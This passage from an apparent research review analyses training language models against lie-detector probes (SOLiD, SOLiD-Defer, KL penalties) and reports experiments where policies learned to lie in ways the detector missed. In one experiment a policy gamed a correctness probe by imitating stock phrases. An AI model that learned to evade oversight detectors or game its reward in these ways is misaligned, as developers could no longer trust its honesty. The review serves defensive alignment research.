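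The study also leaves out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. A monitor could read that reasoning as well as the answer, but long reasoning might make deception harder to detect. The study also didn't test mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, or measure whether the training made its models worse at other tasks.

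## Evidence on the detector's threshold

Both SOLiD studies found that policies became more honest as the detector's TPR rose. Developers set the TPR by choosing a threshold. A high threshold flags few truthful responses but misses more lies, which the policy can learn to tell. A low threshold catches more lies but also flags more truthful responses. Either choice can be called "conservative", since the first limits false alarms and the second limits missed lies.

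### Where the honest policies begin

The detector that Cundy and Gleave trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model offered these choices:

| Threshold | Truthful responses flagged | Lies flagged | Lies missed per 1,000 | GRPO policies trained at about this TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1% | about 68% | 320 | Lied in most responses |
| Middle | 1% | about 91% | 90 | Mostly honest |
| Low | over 10% | over 99% | under 10 | Mostly honest |

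Lowering the detector's threshold to allow ten false alarms per 1,000 truthful responses, rather than one, would have produced a mostly honest policy instead of a deceptive one. This also reduces the number of missed lies per 1,000 from 320 to 90. Lowering the threshold further is a worse tradeoff, because it removes at most 90 more missed lies and adds at least 90 false alarms.

High thresholds also led to deceptive policies in the 2026 experiments. In one set of runs, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained both the detector and the policy on text that the Llama models had written. At a TPR of about 0.6, the 8B policy lied in 84% of its test responses and the 70B policy in 78%.

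### How precisely developers can set a threshold

The 0.1% and 1% in the table are target FPRs, and the true rates may differ. Cundy and Gleave chose their thresholds using 325 entries, each with one truthful response. That sample is too small to confirm an FPR of 0.1%, because a single false alarm would already be a rate of 0.3%. Even if a threshold raises no false alarms on the sample, the true rate could be as high as 0.9% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Confirming a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 truthful responses with no false alarms.

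On the much larger preference dataset, the detector had a TPR of about 50% at an FPR of 0.1%, not 68%, so it missed about half of the lies at that FPR. The threshold intended to give an FPR of 0.1% therefore probably flagged somewhat more truthful responses than intended.

Small differences in how the threshold is calculated can matter as much as a small sample. The code by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of lies caught (TPR) fell from 96% to 73.2%. On DolusChat, a TPR of 96% would be well within the range where GRPO policies stayed honest, whereas 73% is close to the point where they turned deceptive.

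### What the reviews cost

Under ordinary SOLiD, the developer pays for careful labels twice, first to find lies for training the detector and then to review what it flags. Cundy and Gleave give the total as:

careful labels = L/f + N × [TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f)]

Here L is the number of lies needed to train the detector, f is the share of responses that are lies, and N is the number of responses to label. The first term is L/f because the developer has to check an average of 1/f responses to find one lie.

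In the earlier example of 120,000 responses, half of them lies, a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% flags 120,000 × (0.4 + 0.005) = 48,600 responses for review. Only 600 of these are false alarms. When lies are this common, the number of reviews depends almost entirely on how many lies the detector catches.

False alarms matter more when lies are rare. The next table applies the second part of the formula to the three thresholds, treating "over 10%" as 10% and "over 99%" as 99%:

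| TPR and FPR | Reviews if 50% are lies | Reviews if 10% are lies | Reviews if 1% are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% and 0.1% | 40,860 | 8,268 | 935 |
| 91% and 1% | 55,200 | 12,000 | 2,280 |
| 99% and 10% | 65,400 | 22,680 | 13,068 |

Raising the TPR from 91% to 99% requires about two extra reviews for each extra lie caught if half of the responses are lies, 11 if 10% are, and 112 if 1% are. Raising it from 68% to 91% requires only about five per extra lie, even when 1% of responses are lies. A limited budget is therefore a reason to stop at around 91%, but a poor reason to stay at 68%.

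### Comparison with random checks

A developer could skip the detector and send responses to the careful labeller at random. Under Cundy and Gleave's reward values, lying stops earning more than honesty on average once the labeller catches a third of the lies. Random checks therefore need to cover a third of all responses, or 40,000 out of 120,000, however rare lies are. A detector can require fewer checks because it flags fewer lies as lies become rarer.

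Training the detector can use up that saving. If one response in ten is a lie, finding 3,000 lies takes 30,000 careful labels, and a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% then needs 10,680 reviews. The total of 40,680 is slightly more than random checks need. The labels do buy a stronger deterrent, since the average lie is worth −0.4 with the detector and 0.98 with the same number of random checks, against 1 for the truth. (Cundy and Gleave print 0.24 for the random checks, but their formula gives 0.98.)

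A worse detector can require fewer careful labels overall. The detector trained on only 300 lies has the same TPR as the better one but a higher FPR, at 5%. It needs 18,000 careful labels in total, less than half as many as the better detector.

By the same formula, this cheaper detector needs fewer than 40,000 labels if about 1% to 37% of responses are lies. Below 1%, finding even 300 lies by random sampling takes more than 30,000 labels. At one lie in 1,000, it would take 300,000, more than the whole dataset. Developers would then have to instruct a model to lie or take lies from another existing dataset.

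### Detectors trained on borrowed data

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested detectors trained on two other datasets. MASK has 1,000 examples in which models face pressure to lie. TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple statements, half of them false, such as the claim that the daisy is the largest flower in the world.

At a given TPR, these detectors led to roughly as much undetected deception as a detector trained on DolusChat, but they raised many more false alarms. The paper puts the FPR of the MASK detectors on Qwen models above 30% at a TPR of 0.9, and the summary that Hollinsworth and colleagues published on FAR.AI's website gives more exact figures. The last column below uses these rates to calculate the reviews needed for 120,000 responses, 10% of them lies:

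| Detector's training data | Model family | FPR at a TPR of 0.9 | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | Llama | 0.3% | about 11,100 |
| DolusChat | Qwen | 1.9% | about 12,900 |
| MASK | Llama | 3.7% | about 14,800 |
| TrueFalseFacts | Llama | 14% | about 25,900 |
| MASK | Qwen | 43–67% | about 57,200–83,200 |

Borrowed data can save the developer money with Llama, because the developer no longer has to find lies to train the detector. With Qwen, reviewing the flags would cost more than the 40,000 random checks that make the average lie unprofitable.

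The kind of lie in the borrowed data also affects how often a detector raises false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some detectors on parts of MASK. In one part, models deny facts stated in their system prompt, much as in DolusChat, and in another they insist on a falsehood after being challenged. Detectors whose training data included the second part but not the first raised far more false alarms, although the policies ended up about equally deceptive.

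Another experiment added a short exchange after each response, in which the user asks whether the model answered truthfully and the model says yes. The probe reads the activations at that point. For Llama, this made the TrueFalseFacts detector much more accurate, helped the MASK detector slightly and left the DolusChat detector unchanged. For Qwen, it made detectors worse, so a fix that works on one model family may fail on another.

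### Detectors trained on other models' text

A detector trained on the right task can also fail if other models wrote its training examples. The responses in DolusChat came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. To test whether this matters, Hollinsworth and colleagues had the 8B and 70B Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompts. They usually got the deceptive answers by adding an instruction to deceive. A language model checked each answer, and about 90% of the prompts yielded a usable pair.

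They then trained detectors on either Llama's own text or the other models' text, and used each detector to label both kinds. The worst combination was a detector trained on the other models' text and applied to Llama's own. For the 8B model at high TPRs, it flagged more than half of all truthful responses. Training on Llama's text and labeling the other models' text caused nearly as many false alarms at 70B. A detector trained on and applied to the 70B model's own text kept the FPR low up to a TPR of about 0.9.

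Matching the texts did not always make the policy more honest. At 8B, policies trained on Llama's own text lied more than those trained on the other models' text, whichever detector labelled the data. At 70B, the differences were mostly within the noise. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the other models' responses are easier for a probe to classify because they are shorter and follow instructions better. A detector may therefore look more accurate on the original DolusChat than it would be on a policy's own writing.

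The harm appears as false alarms in these comparisons because the team compared detectors at the same TPR, measured on the task data, which they could do because they knew which DolusChat responses were lies. A developer who held the FPR at 1% would see no rise in false alarms, but the detector would catch fewer lies. For Qwen and MASK, the TPR would be below 0.9, perhaps far below, since reaching 0.9 takes an FPR of 43%. The policy would then train at a TPR where lying earns more reward than honesty, and the developer's review costs would not reveal the problem.

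A developer who reuses an old threshold controls neither rate. In a related setting, *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. With one detector, a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged 12–27% of harmless prompts from real users.

### Rejecting flagged responses without review

SOLiD-Defer marks down every flagged response immediately, without review. The share of careful labels this saves depends on how many are needed to train the detector. If one response in ten is a lie, training the detector on 3,000 lies takes 30,000 of the 40,680 careful labels, so deferring saves only about a quarter of them. With the detector trained on 300 lies, it saves 15,000 of 18,000.

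The risk is that false alarms now affect the labels. Cundy and Gleave ran preliminary GRPO experiments that differed from ordinary SOLiD only in the payoffs. At TPRs between 50% and 90%, the results were similar but noisier, and most policies trained at 80–90% were mostly honest. Above 90%, deception rose again, mainly because one policy trained at 95% lied much more than the others.

One suggested explanation is that the reward model learned about the detector from its false alarms. With 58,500 pairs, a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 10%, there are 585 missed lies and 5,850 flagged truths. Under ordinary SOLiD, the careful labeller corrects the false alarms, so only the missed lies reveal the detector's errors. Under SOLiD-Defer, the labels also reveal which truthful responses the detector flags. A reward model could learn from these labels what wording leads to a flag, and then give higher scores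 to lies that avoid that wording.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such rise. At TPRs of 0.9 and above, the two methods each led to undetected deception in roughly 10–20% of responses, for both the 8B and 70B Llama models. This is a weak test of the explanation when the detector is trained on DolusChat, because such detectors raise few false alarms. Even at a TPR of 1.0, one flagged only 10.3% of the 8B model's truthful responses.

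On the 8B model, the MASK detector flagged about half of all truthful responses at a TPR of 0.99, yet SOLiD-Defer led to about as much undetected deception as ordinary SOLiD with the same detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that plainly honest responses may still receive more reward on average than ambiguous ones, which would push the policy towards plain honesty.

The 2026 results deserve more weight because they cover two model sizes and a much higher FPR, while the 2025 rise depends largely on one policy. If false alarms alone caused policies to learn to evade the detector, evasion should have been obvious at an FPR near 50%. The simplest explanation is that the 2025 policy was an outlier.

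But the new experiments do not rule out Cundy and Gleave's explanation. The new reward models made two passes over the data instead of four, so they had less opportunity to learn how the detector behaves. A modest rise could also fall within each evaluation's margin of error, which is about five percentage points either way. Developers who use a stronger reward model would need to repeat the test.

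The website summary by Hollinsworth and colleagues is more cautious than their paper. It says that SOLiD-Defer matches ordinary SOLiD only while the FPR is low, and that a shift in the data could stop it from doing so. This warning could hold for Qwen, although the 8B result at an FPR near 50% seems to contradict it. Honesty earns more reward than lying on average only if 3·TPR − 2·FPR is greater than 1. The MASK detectors for Qwen approached an FPR of 100% at the highest TPRs, which would lower the left side to about 0.97. Lying would then earn slightly more reward than honesty, even for a policy that cannot tell which lies the detector misses. SOLiD-Defer has been tested with a MASK detector only on Llama models, so nobody has checked whether this happens with Qwen.

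SOLiD-Defer could also make honest responses less useful, and DolusChat does not measure this. For example, if a detector tends to flag blunt admissions, a policy could learn to make them vaguer.

### Setting a threshold in practice

For training, these results favour choosing the TPR first and then measuring the resulting FPR. Cundy and Gleave recommend a TPR above 90% on the kind of data the detector will label. If the resulting reviews are too expensive, raising the threshold saves money but lets more lies through. Better training data for the detector can lower the FPR without letting more lies through, and Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to spend on such data first. They also advise training the detector on the model's own text if the policy will learn from that text.

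The 90% figure may not hold for other data or stronger reward models. A TPR of 91% measured on 325 lies could also be off by about three percentage points either way. Finding 325 lies by random checks requires carefully labeling about 3,250 responses if one in ten is a lie, and 32,500 if one in 100 is.

Instructing a model to lie is an easier way to get test cases. But Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a detector that missed most uninstructed lies, so a developer who sets the threshold using instructed lies should treat the resulting true positive rate (TPR) as an optimistic estimate.

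The TPR can also collapse during training. A developer can detect this by carefully labeling a small random sample of the policy's unflagged responses, but not by reviewing only flagged ones. Twenty such labels would have been enough to expose the GRPO policy from 2025 that lied in 93% of its responses. If only 1% of unflagged responses are lies, a developer needs about 300 labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

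A single threshold may not be the best design either. Cundy and Gleave suggest relying on the detector when its score is extremely high or low, and paying for human review only when the score is in between. This would cost less than ordinary SOLiD. It would miss lies that score as low as the truth, unless the developer also checked some low-scoring responses at random. Some of the lies from their GRPO policies scored nearly that low.

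## Evidence on KL regularisation

A developer who cannot accept a lower threshold can instead raise β, the weight of the KL penalty. In their website summary, Hollinsworth and colleagues name two defences against evasion, this penalty and keeping the detector out of the reward. The penalty discourages lying only indirectly, by penalising large changes in behaviour. Its effect therefore depends on how honest the reference model is and how well the reward model has learned which lies the detector misses.

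### The ideal policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, training with a KL penalty maximises the policy's average value of:

reward(y) − β × log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Suppose this quantity is higher for response A than for response B. The policy can then improve its average by moving a little probability from B to A, which raises the penalty on A and lowers it on B. It has nothing left to gain once the quantity equals the same constant, C, for every response. Solving for π(y) gives:

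π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) × exp(−C/β)

The last factor is the same for all responses and only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If a reference model lies 20% of the time and a detector catches 70% of its lies (a TPR of 0.7), then 80% of its responses are truthful, 14% are flagged lies and 6% are missed lies. A missed lie earns one point more than the truth under SOLiD's payoffs, so the ideal policy's ratio of missed lies to truths is exp(1/β) times the reference model's. The reference model's ratio is 6 to 80, so missed lies outnumber truths under the ideal policy when exp(1/β) exceeds 13.3, which means β is below about 0.39. This threshold falls to about 0.27 at a TPR of 0.9 and 0.17 at 0.99.

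The next table gives the share of the ideal policy's responses that are lies of either kind:

| β | TPR 0.7 | TPR 0.9 | TPR 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 9% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 41% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 79% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% |

At a TPR of 0.99, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 makes the policy slightly more honest, because at that point training mostly removes lies that the detector flags. If β falls further, the increase in lies that the detector misses outweighs this reduction.

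Cundy and Gleave normally used a β of 0.1, at which an ideal optimiser would lie almost all the time at any of these TPRs. The detector would have to catch more than 99.98% of lies before truths outnumbered missed lies. Yet their GRPO policies were mostly honest at TPRs above 90%, so training must not have fully optimised the objective.

The most likely reason, as Cundy and Gleave suggest, is that the reward model has not learned to distinguish the few missed lies in its data from the others. If it gives every lie the average reward for lying, the optimal policy almost never lies, even when β is 0.1.

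### How real training differs

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the payoffs exactly. With unlimited data, training on Bradley-Terry labels would recover the differences between payoffs. But the reward models in the 2026 experiments were trained with label smoothing, which treats each label as if it had a 5% chance of being wrong. This shrinks the advantage of a missed lie over the truth from 1 point to about 0.89, and lowers the break-even values of β by the same 11%.

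It also assumes that the detector catches the reference model's lies as often as it catches the dataset's. But the detector that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested flagged only 9% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's uninstructed lies. If the detection rate were that low for the reference model here, missed lies would start at 18% of responses and would outnumber truths at any β below 0.68.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns a one-point gap into about three points in a group with seven truthful responses and one missed lie. The effect on the final policy depends on whether the KL penalty is applied before or after this division. Cundy and Gleave define the return as the reward minus the KL penalty. If the algorithm normalises that whole return, the ideal policy stays the same, because under that policy every response has the same return and there are no differences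 to magnify. If it normalises only the rewards and applies the penalty afterwards, a β of 0.1 acts like about 0.03 in this group.

Finally, a real policy learns only from the responses it samples, while an ideal optimiser considers every possible response. Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs used about 290 batches of 512 responses, with two updates per batch. Cundy and Gleave also added a small bonus for varied text. The formula omits this bonus, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did not use it.

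### What a fixed KL budget allows

Instead of fixing β, a developer can fix the distance itself. This gives a guarantee that holds for any reward and any training algorithm. Suppose that some kind of response has probability p under the reference model and q under the policy. Then:

KL ≥ q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The two sides are equal if the policy changes only how often it gives that kind of response. Any other change to its text adds to the KL divergence. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

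If a reference model lies in 20% of its responses, detectors with TPRs of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 miss lies in 6%, 2% and 0.2% of responses. With a KL budget of 0.15 nats per response, these rates can rise to at most about 23%, 14% and 6%, respectively.

Hollinsworth and colleagues held the KL divergence at 0.15, but whether these limits apply to their policies depends on whether that figure is per response or per token. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, estimates the divergence for a whole response by adding up the differences in log-probability over its tokens. Some code reports the average per token instead. For a response of 50 tokens, 0.15 nats per token comes to 7.5 nats. That would allow even a policy that told nothing but lies the detector missed, which would need 6.2 nats if such lies made up 0.2% of the reference model's responses.

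The 2026 paper does not specify which it means. Its formula treats the response as a whole, but its results fit that reading poorly. At a TPR of 0.7, the 8-billion-parameter reference model lied in 47% of its responses and the trained policy in 74%. That increase alone takes at least 0.15 nats per response, so the policy would have had to spend its entire budget on lying more often and change nothing else. (Under the older judging instructions, which missed more lies, the rise was from 39% to 57.5% and takes only 0.07 nats.)

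Hollinsworth and colleagues also chose 0.15 to overlap with the divergences in the 2025 experiments. But the 2025 policy that lied in 93% of its responses must have diverged from its reference model by more than 1 nat per response, if that model lied about as often as the original Llama. So 0.15 is probably an average per token, and the limits of 23% and 6% are not guaranteed to hold for the 2026 policies.

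### Varying β

Cundy and Gleave tested the KL penalty by training GRPO policies with different values of β, with the detector set to a TPR of either about 68% or about 91%. At the lower TPR, about 90% of responses were lies that the detector missed when β was below 0.05. The lying rate fell towards zero as β increased.

A perfect reward model would not produce a lying rate near zero. If the reference model lies 20% of the time, the ideal policy at this TPR lies in at least 16% of its responses whatever the value of β, because a stronger penalty eventually returns it to the reference model. The near-zero rate suggests that the reward model gave low scores to most lies, including many that the detector had missed. The policy therefore learned to avoid lies in general when β was high, but when β was low it could move far enough from the reference model to exploit the particular lies that the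 reward model scored highly.

Lowering β had much less effect at a TPR of about 91%. This is also consistent with a reward model trained on too few missed lies to recognise them, since the KL penalty would then have little to restrain. The penalty therefore matters most when the detector is mediocre. A developer could use it in case the TPR turns out lower than expected, for example because the policy's lies differ from those in the test set.

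Weak penalties also changed how the policies wrote. At a β of 0.001, every response followed a template that anyone reading several of them would notice. It opened with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and then filled in a few phrases from the prompt. At the usual β of 0.1, the text was varied and fluent, even from policies that lied in most of their responses. A moderate penalty can therefore remove this warning sign while the policy still lies.

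Cundy and Gleave found that β made no significant difference with DPO, whose policies lied in fewer than 10% of responses even when β was extremely low. They take this as a sign that DPO stays fairly truthful however weak the regularisation. But they tested this only at a TPR of about 90%, where GRPO policies didn't respond much to β either. It isn't known whether DPO would stay honest with a weak penalty and a TPR of 70%.

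### Holding the KL divergence steady

Hollinsworth and colleagues used a controller to adjust β during training so that the divergence stayed near a target. The idea goes back to early work on training language models from human feedback.

Their controller raises β in response to how far the divergence is above the target, how long it has been there and how fast it is rising. If the divergence reaches 0.25 when the target is 0.15, the excess alone adds 0.5 to β. When the divergence drops below the target, β can fall, but never below 0.05. The controller kept the divergence close to 0.15 throughout the experiments.

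For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median β ranged from 0.09 to 0.20 across five TPRs. The median was lowest at the highest TPR, which makes sense if a policy gains less by moving away from the reference model when the detector misses few lies. At the lowest TPR, β briefly reached 7.76. Most of the medians were higher than Cundy and Gleave's 0.1, but all were too low to make an ideal optimiser honest. Starting from a reference model that lies 20% of the time, it would lie in at least 88% of its responses at each of these TPRs.

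Hollinsworth and colleagues also repeated the Llama runs with a fixed β to check whether the controller had produced their results. Without the controller, the divergence varied with model size and was greater at lower TPRs, but the undetected deception rates were very close to those from the runs with the controller. This supports their finding that larger models told fewer undetected lies, and suggests that, within the range these runs covered, the size of the divergence mattered less than what the reward model rewarded.

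The controlled 2026 experiments do not show how much the penalty itself contributed to honesty, because they used a target of 0.15 throughout. The evidence that a stronger penalty reduces lying comes from the 2025 sweep, which covers one model size and two TPRs.

### The reference model's own lies

A KL penalty holds the policy close to the reference model, whether or not that model is honest. The divergence needed to reach each extreme shows how much this matters. To give only one kind of response, a policy needs a divergence of log(1/p), where p is the share of such responses under the reference model:

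| Reference model | Nats to tell only the truth | Nats to tell only missed lies, TPR 0.7 | TPR 0.9 | TPR 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies 20% of the time | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Lies 80% of the time | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

Complete honesty requires far less divergence from the more honest reference model than complete evasion does, so the KL penalty favours honesty. The policy only has to drop its few lies to become honest, whereas evasion requires making rare missed lies common. The advantage of honesty is much smaller when the reference model lies 80% of the time, and at a TPR of 0.7, telling only missed lies requires less divergence than telling only the truth. This case is plausible, since the smallest models in the 2026 experiments lied about 80% of the time before any of this training.

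Hollinsworth and colleagues used regressions to estimate the reference model's influence. For each of fourteen sets of experiments, they predicted each policy's undetected deception rate from the reference model's own rate and the reward model's preference for lies the detector missed over honest responses, with both predictors on the same scale. Both were associated with more deception in every set. The difference between their effects was not statistically significant in twelve of the fourteen.

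In the other two sets, the reward model clearly mattered more, and the reference model had no detectable effect. One set used detectors trained on the model's own text, and the other used detectors trained on simple true and false statements.

The result in twelve of the fourteen sets is weaker evidence for equal influence than it appears, because some sets contained fewer than ten runs, too few to detect a moderate difference. The team also didn't vary either predictor independently, so something that affects both, such as model size, could inflate both estimates. They describe the results as suggestive. They also sorted runs into low, middle and high groups on one predictor, and the other still predicted deception within each group.

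SOLiD can make the reference model less honest before reinforcement learning starts, because it fine-tunes that model on the chosen responses, some of which are lies. At a TPR of 0.7, the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of lying rose from 30% to 47% of responses. During reinforcement learning, the KL penalty then discouraged the policy from moving away from this more deceptive model. Developers could instead compute the penalty against the original model or fine-tune the reference model only on responses they have checked, but neither SOLiD study compared these options.

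At a β of 0.1, the optimal policy would not be honest even if the reference model were very honest. If the reference model lied only 2% of the time and the detector caught 99% of those lies, the optimal policy would still lie in about 82% of its responses. A more honest reference model helps mainly by making missed lies so rare that neither the reward model nor the policy is likely to learn about them.

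### The cost of a strong penalty

The KL penalty restricts useful changes as much as harmful ones. If the reference model gives a particularly helpful kind of answer 6% of the time, then under a KL limit of 0.15 nats per response that share can rise to at most 23%, the same maximum as for missed lies, even though training usually aims to make such answers common.

Removing a fairly rare behaviour takes much less divergence than making one common. With the same KL budget, a policy could reduce its lying from 20% of responses to about 2%. A strong penalty therefore best suits a model that already does its job well and only needs to stop lying, and is a poor fit for training that teaches new skills.

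Cundy and Gleave doubt that frontier developers would accept a KL penalty as strong as theirs, because reasoning models are trained with ever lower values of β. The RLHF Book shows a public run of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, trained with GRPO and no KL penalty for about a million responses. The reward rose steadily, and the book's lecture describes the result as healthy. But that run rewarded answers that a program could verify. If a reward model gives higher rewards to lies the detector misses, then without the penalty nothing in the objective would discourage the policy from telling them.

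Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that very aggressive training may exceed their target divergence of 0.15, but they cite a final training run by Ettinger and colleagues that reached only 0.075. A low β does not always produce a large divergence, since training may stop early or further changes to the policy may add little reward.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

For some rewards, a small KL divergence offers no protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. It considers heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extremely large errors are then rare, but still likely enough that a policy can exploit them while keeping its KL divergence small.

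If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then provably some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model but occasionally gives a response with an enormous reward. If the enormous rewards come from errors in the reward, the policy's responses are no better on average than the reference model's.

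For example, suppose that the reference model's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A reward above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds at least about 10 points to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 adds the same 10 points but requires only 0.0003 nats. With even more extreme rewards, the policy can make the same gain with even less divergence. If the probability instead fell exponentially, as e⁻ˣ, both changes would require about 10 nats.

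In SOLiD, a policy cannot gain much reward from rare lies, because payoffs range from −1 to 2 and a lie the detector misses earns at most one point more than the truth. If 1% of a policy's responses are missed lies, it gains at most 0.01 points over an honest policy, however unusual those lies are. To gain much more, it has to lie often, which must increase the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case.

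But the policy in a SOLiD experiment is trained on the reward model's scores, and only Cundy and Gleave's categorical reward model has a built-in maximum score, which is 2. An ordinary reward model could in principle give some strange text an enormous score.

Kwa and colleagues looked for such scores in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and found distributions that mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for the text that the larger model would score highest. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and was extremely improbable under the reference model. Using it in 1% of responses would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. They found no sign of the catastrophic case, but they could search only a tiny fraction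 of possible texts, and neither model was trained on labels from a lie detector.

Bounded rewards can still lead to ordinary failure. In the worked example above, no reward exceeds 2, yet the ideal policy at a β of 0.1 lies in at least 98% of its responses. Kwa and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors. Weakening the penalty raises true value without limit if the errors are independent of a response's true value and that value has no upper limit. A lie detector's errors are not independent of true value, because the extra point for a missed lie goes only to lies.

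## Experiments that put the detector directly into the reward

SOLiD keeps the detector's score out of the reward, but developers can instead skip the labelling step and include a detector's score for every response in the reward. This takes few resources, but it gives the policy direct feedback on which responses the detector misses. Researchers have tried it with probes, language models as judges and substitutes for human evaluators. Most of these experiments targeted flattery, factual errors or toxic language, so their results apply to lie detectors only by analogy.

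### Choosing among responses with a probe

An early experiment dealt with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe on about 400 examples to recognise sycophantic answers. The probe read the activations of a reward model whose weights stayed fixed. They subtracted its score from the ordinary reward:

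new reward = reward − λ × sycophancy score

They set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much between responses as the reward did.

They tested the new reward without training a policy on it. An open model wrote up to 32 comments on a poem, and they kept the comment with the highest reward. To measure sycophancy, they told the model that the user liked or disliked the poem, and GPT-4 judged whether the comment was more positive than one written without that information. If the user's opinion had no effect, the rate of more positive comments would be similar in both cases. On 300 poems, the gap between the two rates grew with the number of candidates under the ordinary reward and shrank under the new one.

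GPT-4's verdicts were not part of the reward, so they are an independent but noisy measure. In a small test, GPT-4 changed its verdict 17.5% of the time when the two comments swapped places, so Papadatos and Freedman asked for each verdict in both orders.

Choosing the best of 32 responses is also mild optimisation. It can make a response at most 32 times as likely, whereas the ideal policy at a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a response by about 22,000 for each extra point of reward. Because no weights change, a trick that works on one prompt does not become more likely on later prompts.

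### Rewarding a model for correcting its errors

Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used probe scores to train Google's open model Gemma-3-12B on questions that call for long factual answers. One probe marks each claim in an answer, and a second estimates whether the claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and their scores enter the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that could search the web, labeled the examples used to train these probes.

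The team took several precautions against exploitation. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The same model rated each retraction or correction for legibility and relevance, and the reward was the product of all three scores, so gibberish that fooled a probe would earn little. Since retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, the team adjusted the reward to keep the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

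On 999 held-out prompts, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained policy making fewer false claims. The other 48 came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it. These insertions made the rest of the answer more accurate (35 points) and fixed errors already made (13 points). The 58% figure also depends on sampling 32 versions of each insertion and using the probes to choose the best.

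Much of the benefit did not require training on the probes' scores. Prasad and colleagues report that inserting the untrained model's own corrections already gave a 24.9% reduction, because the corrections affected the text that followed. The 10% figure is the best estimate of how much training changed the policy's ordinary writing. That change was a side effect, since the reward covered only how the policy handled flagged claims.

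The policy showed little sign of having evaded the probes. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become vague. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. The reward probes worked about equally well on the trained policy's own activations, though the team checked this on only one training run.

Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and measured the hallucination rates. The results would therefore reveal errors that only the probes missed, but errors that Gemini also missed would count as successes. The team manually audited Gemini's labels to reduce this risk. They also acknowledge that further optimisation might change the outcome, and the share of errors the policy corrected was still rising when training stopped after 360 steps. Probe scores for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800,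 compared with an estimated $344,000 to have Gemini grade the same responses.

### A correctness probe as the only reward

A much smaller experiment had the opposite result. In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers to reach a target. A probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether its answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98. They then made the probe's score the only reward for 100 steps of RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt. An exact verifier checked whether the answers were actually correct, but its results were not used in training.

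| Starting model | Probe score | Verifier score in training | Correct first answers in later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained with the verifier | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.32 | 55% → 24% |
| Trained only on example solutions | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 29% → 7% |

Yeung and Ramaswamy report losses of 25 and 22 percentage points, but the two figures come from different columns. On the later test, the losses were 31 and 22 points. The verifier scores probably understate the damage because the verifier gives 0.1 to a wrong answer in the right format.

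The policies had learned to imitate the style of a correct solution. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase, such as "step by step" and "therefore". Of the responses from the model trained with the verifier, 15% contained at least three kinds, and responses with more of these phrases were more likely to be correct. After training on the probe, every response from the second policy contained at least three kinds, and the phrases no longer predicted correctness. The reasoning in one response led to (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84, when the target was 25.

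When the same probe was used only to select answers, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Yeung and Ramaswamy also argue that the probe would be safe as a baseline, the quantity that RLOO subtracts from each reward to reduce noise. Each response's baseline would be the average probe score of the other responses to the prompt, so a response could not raise its own reward by fooling the probe. The argument is sound in theory, but they did not test it.

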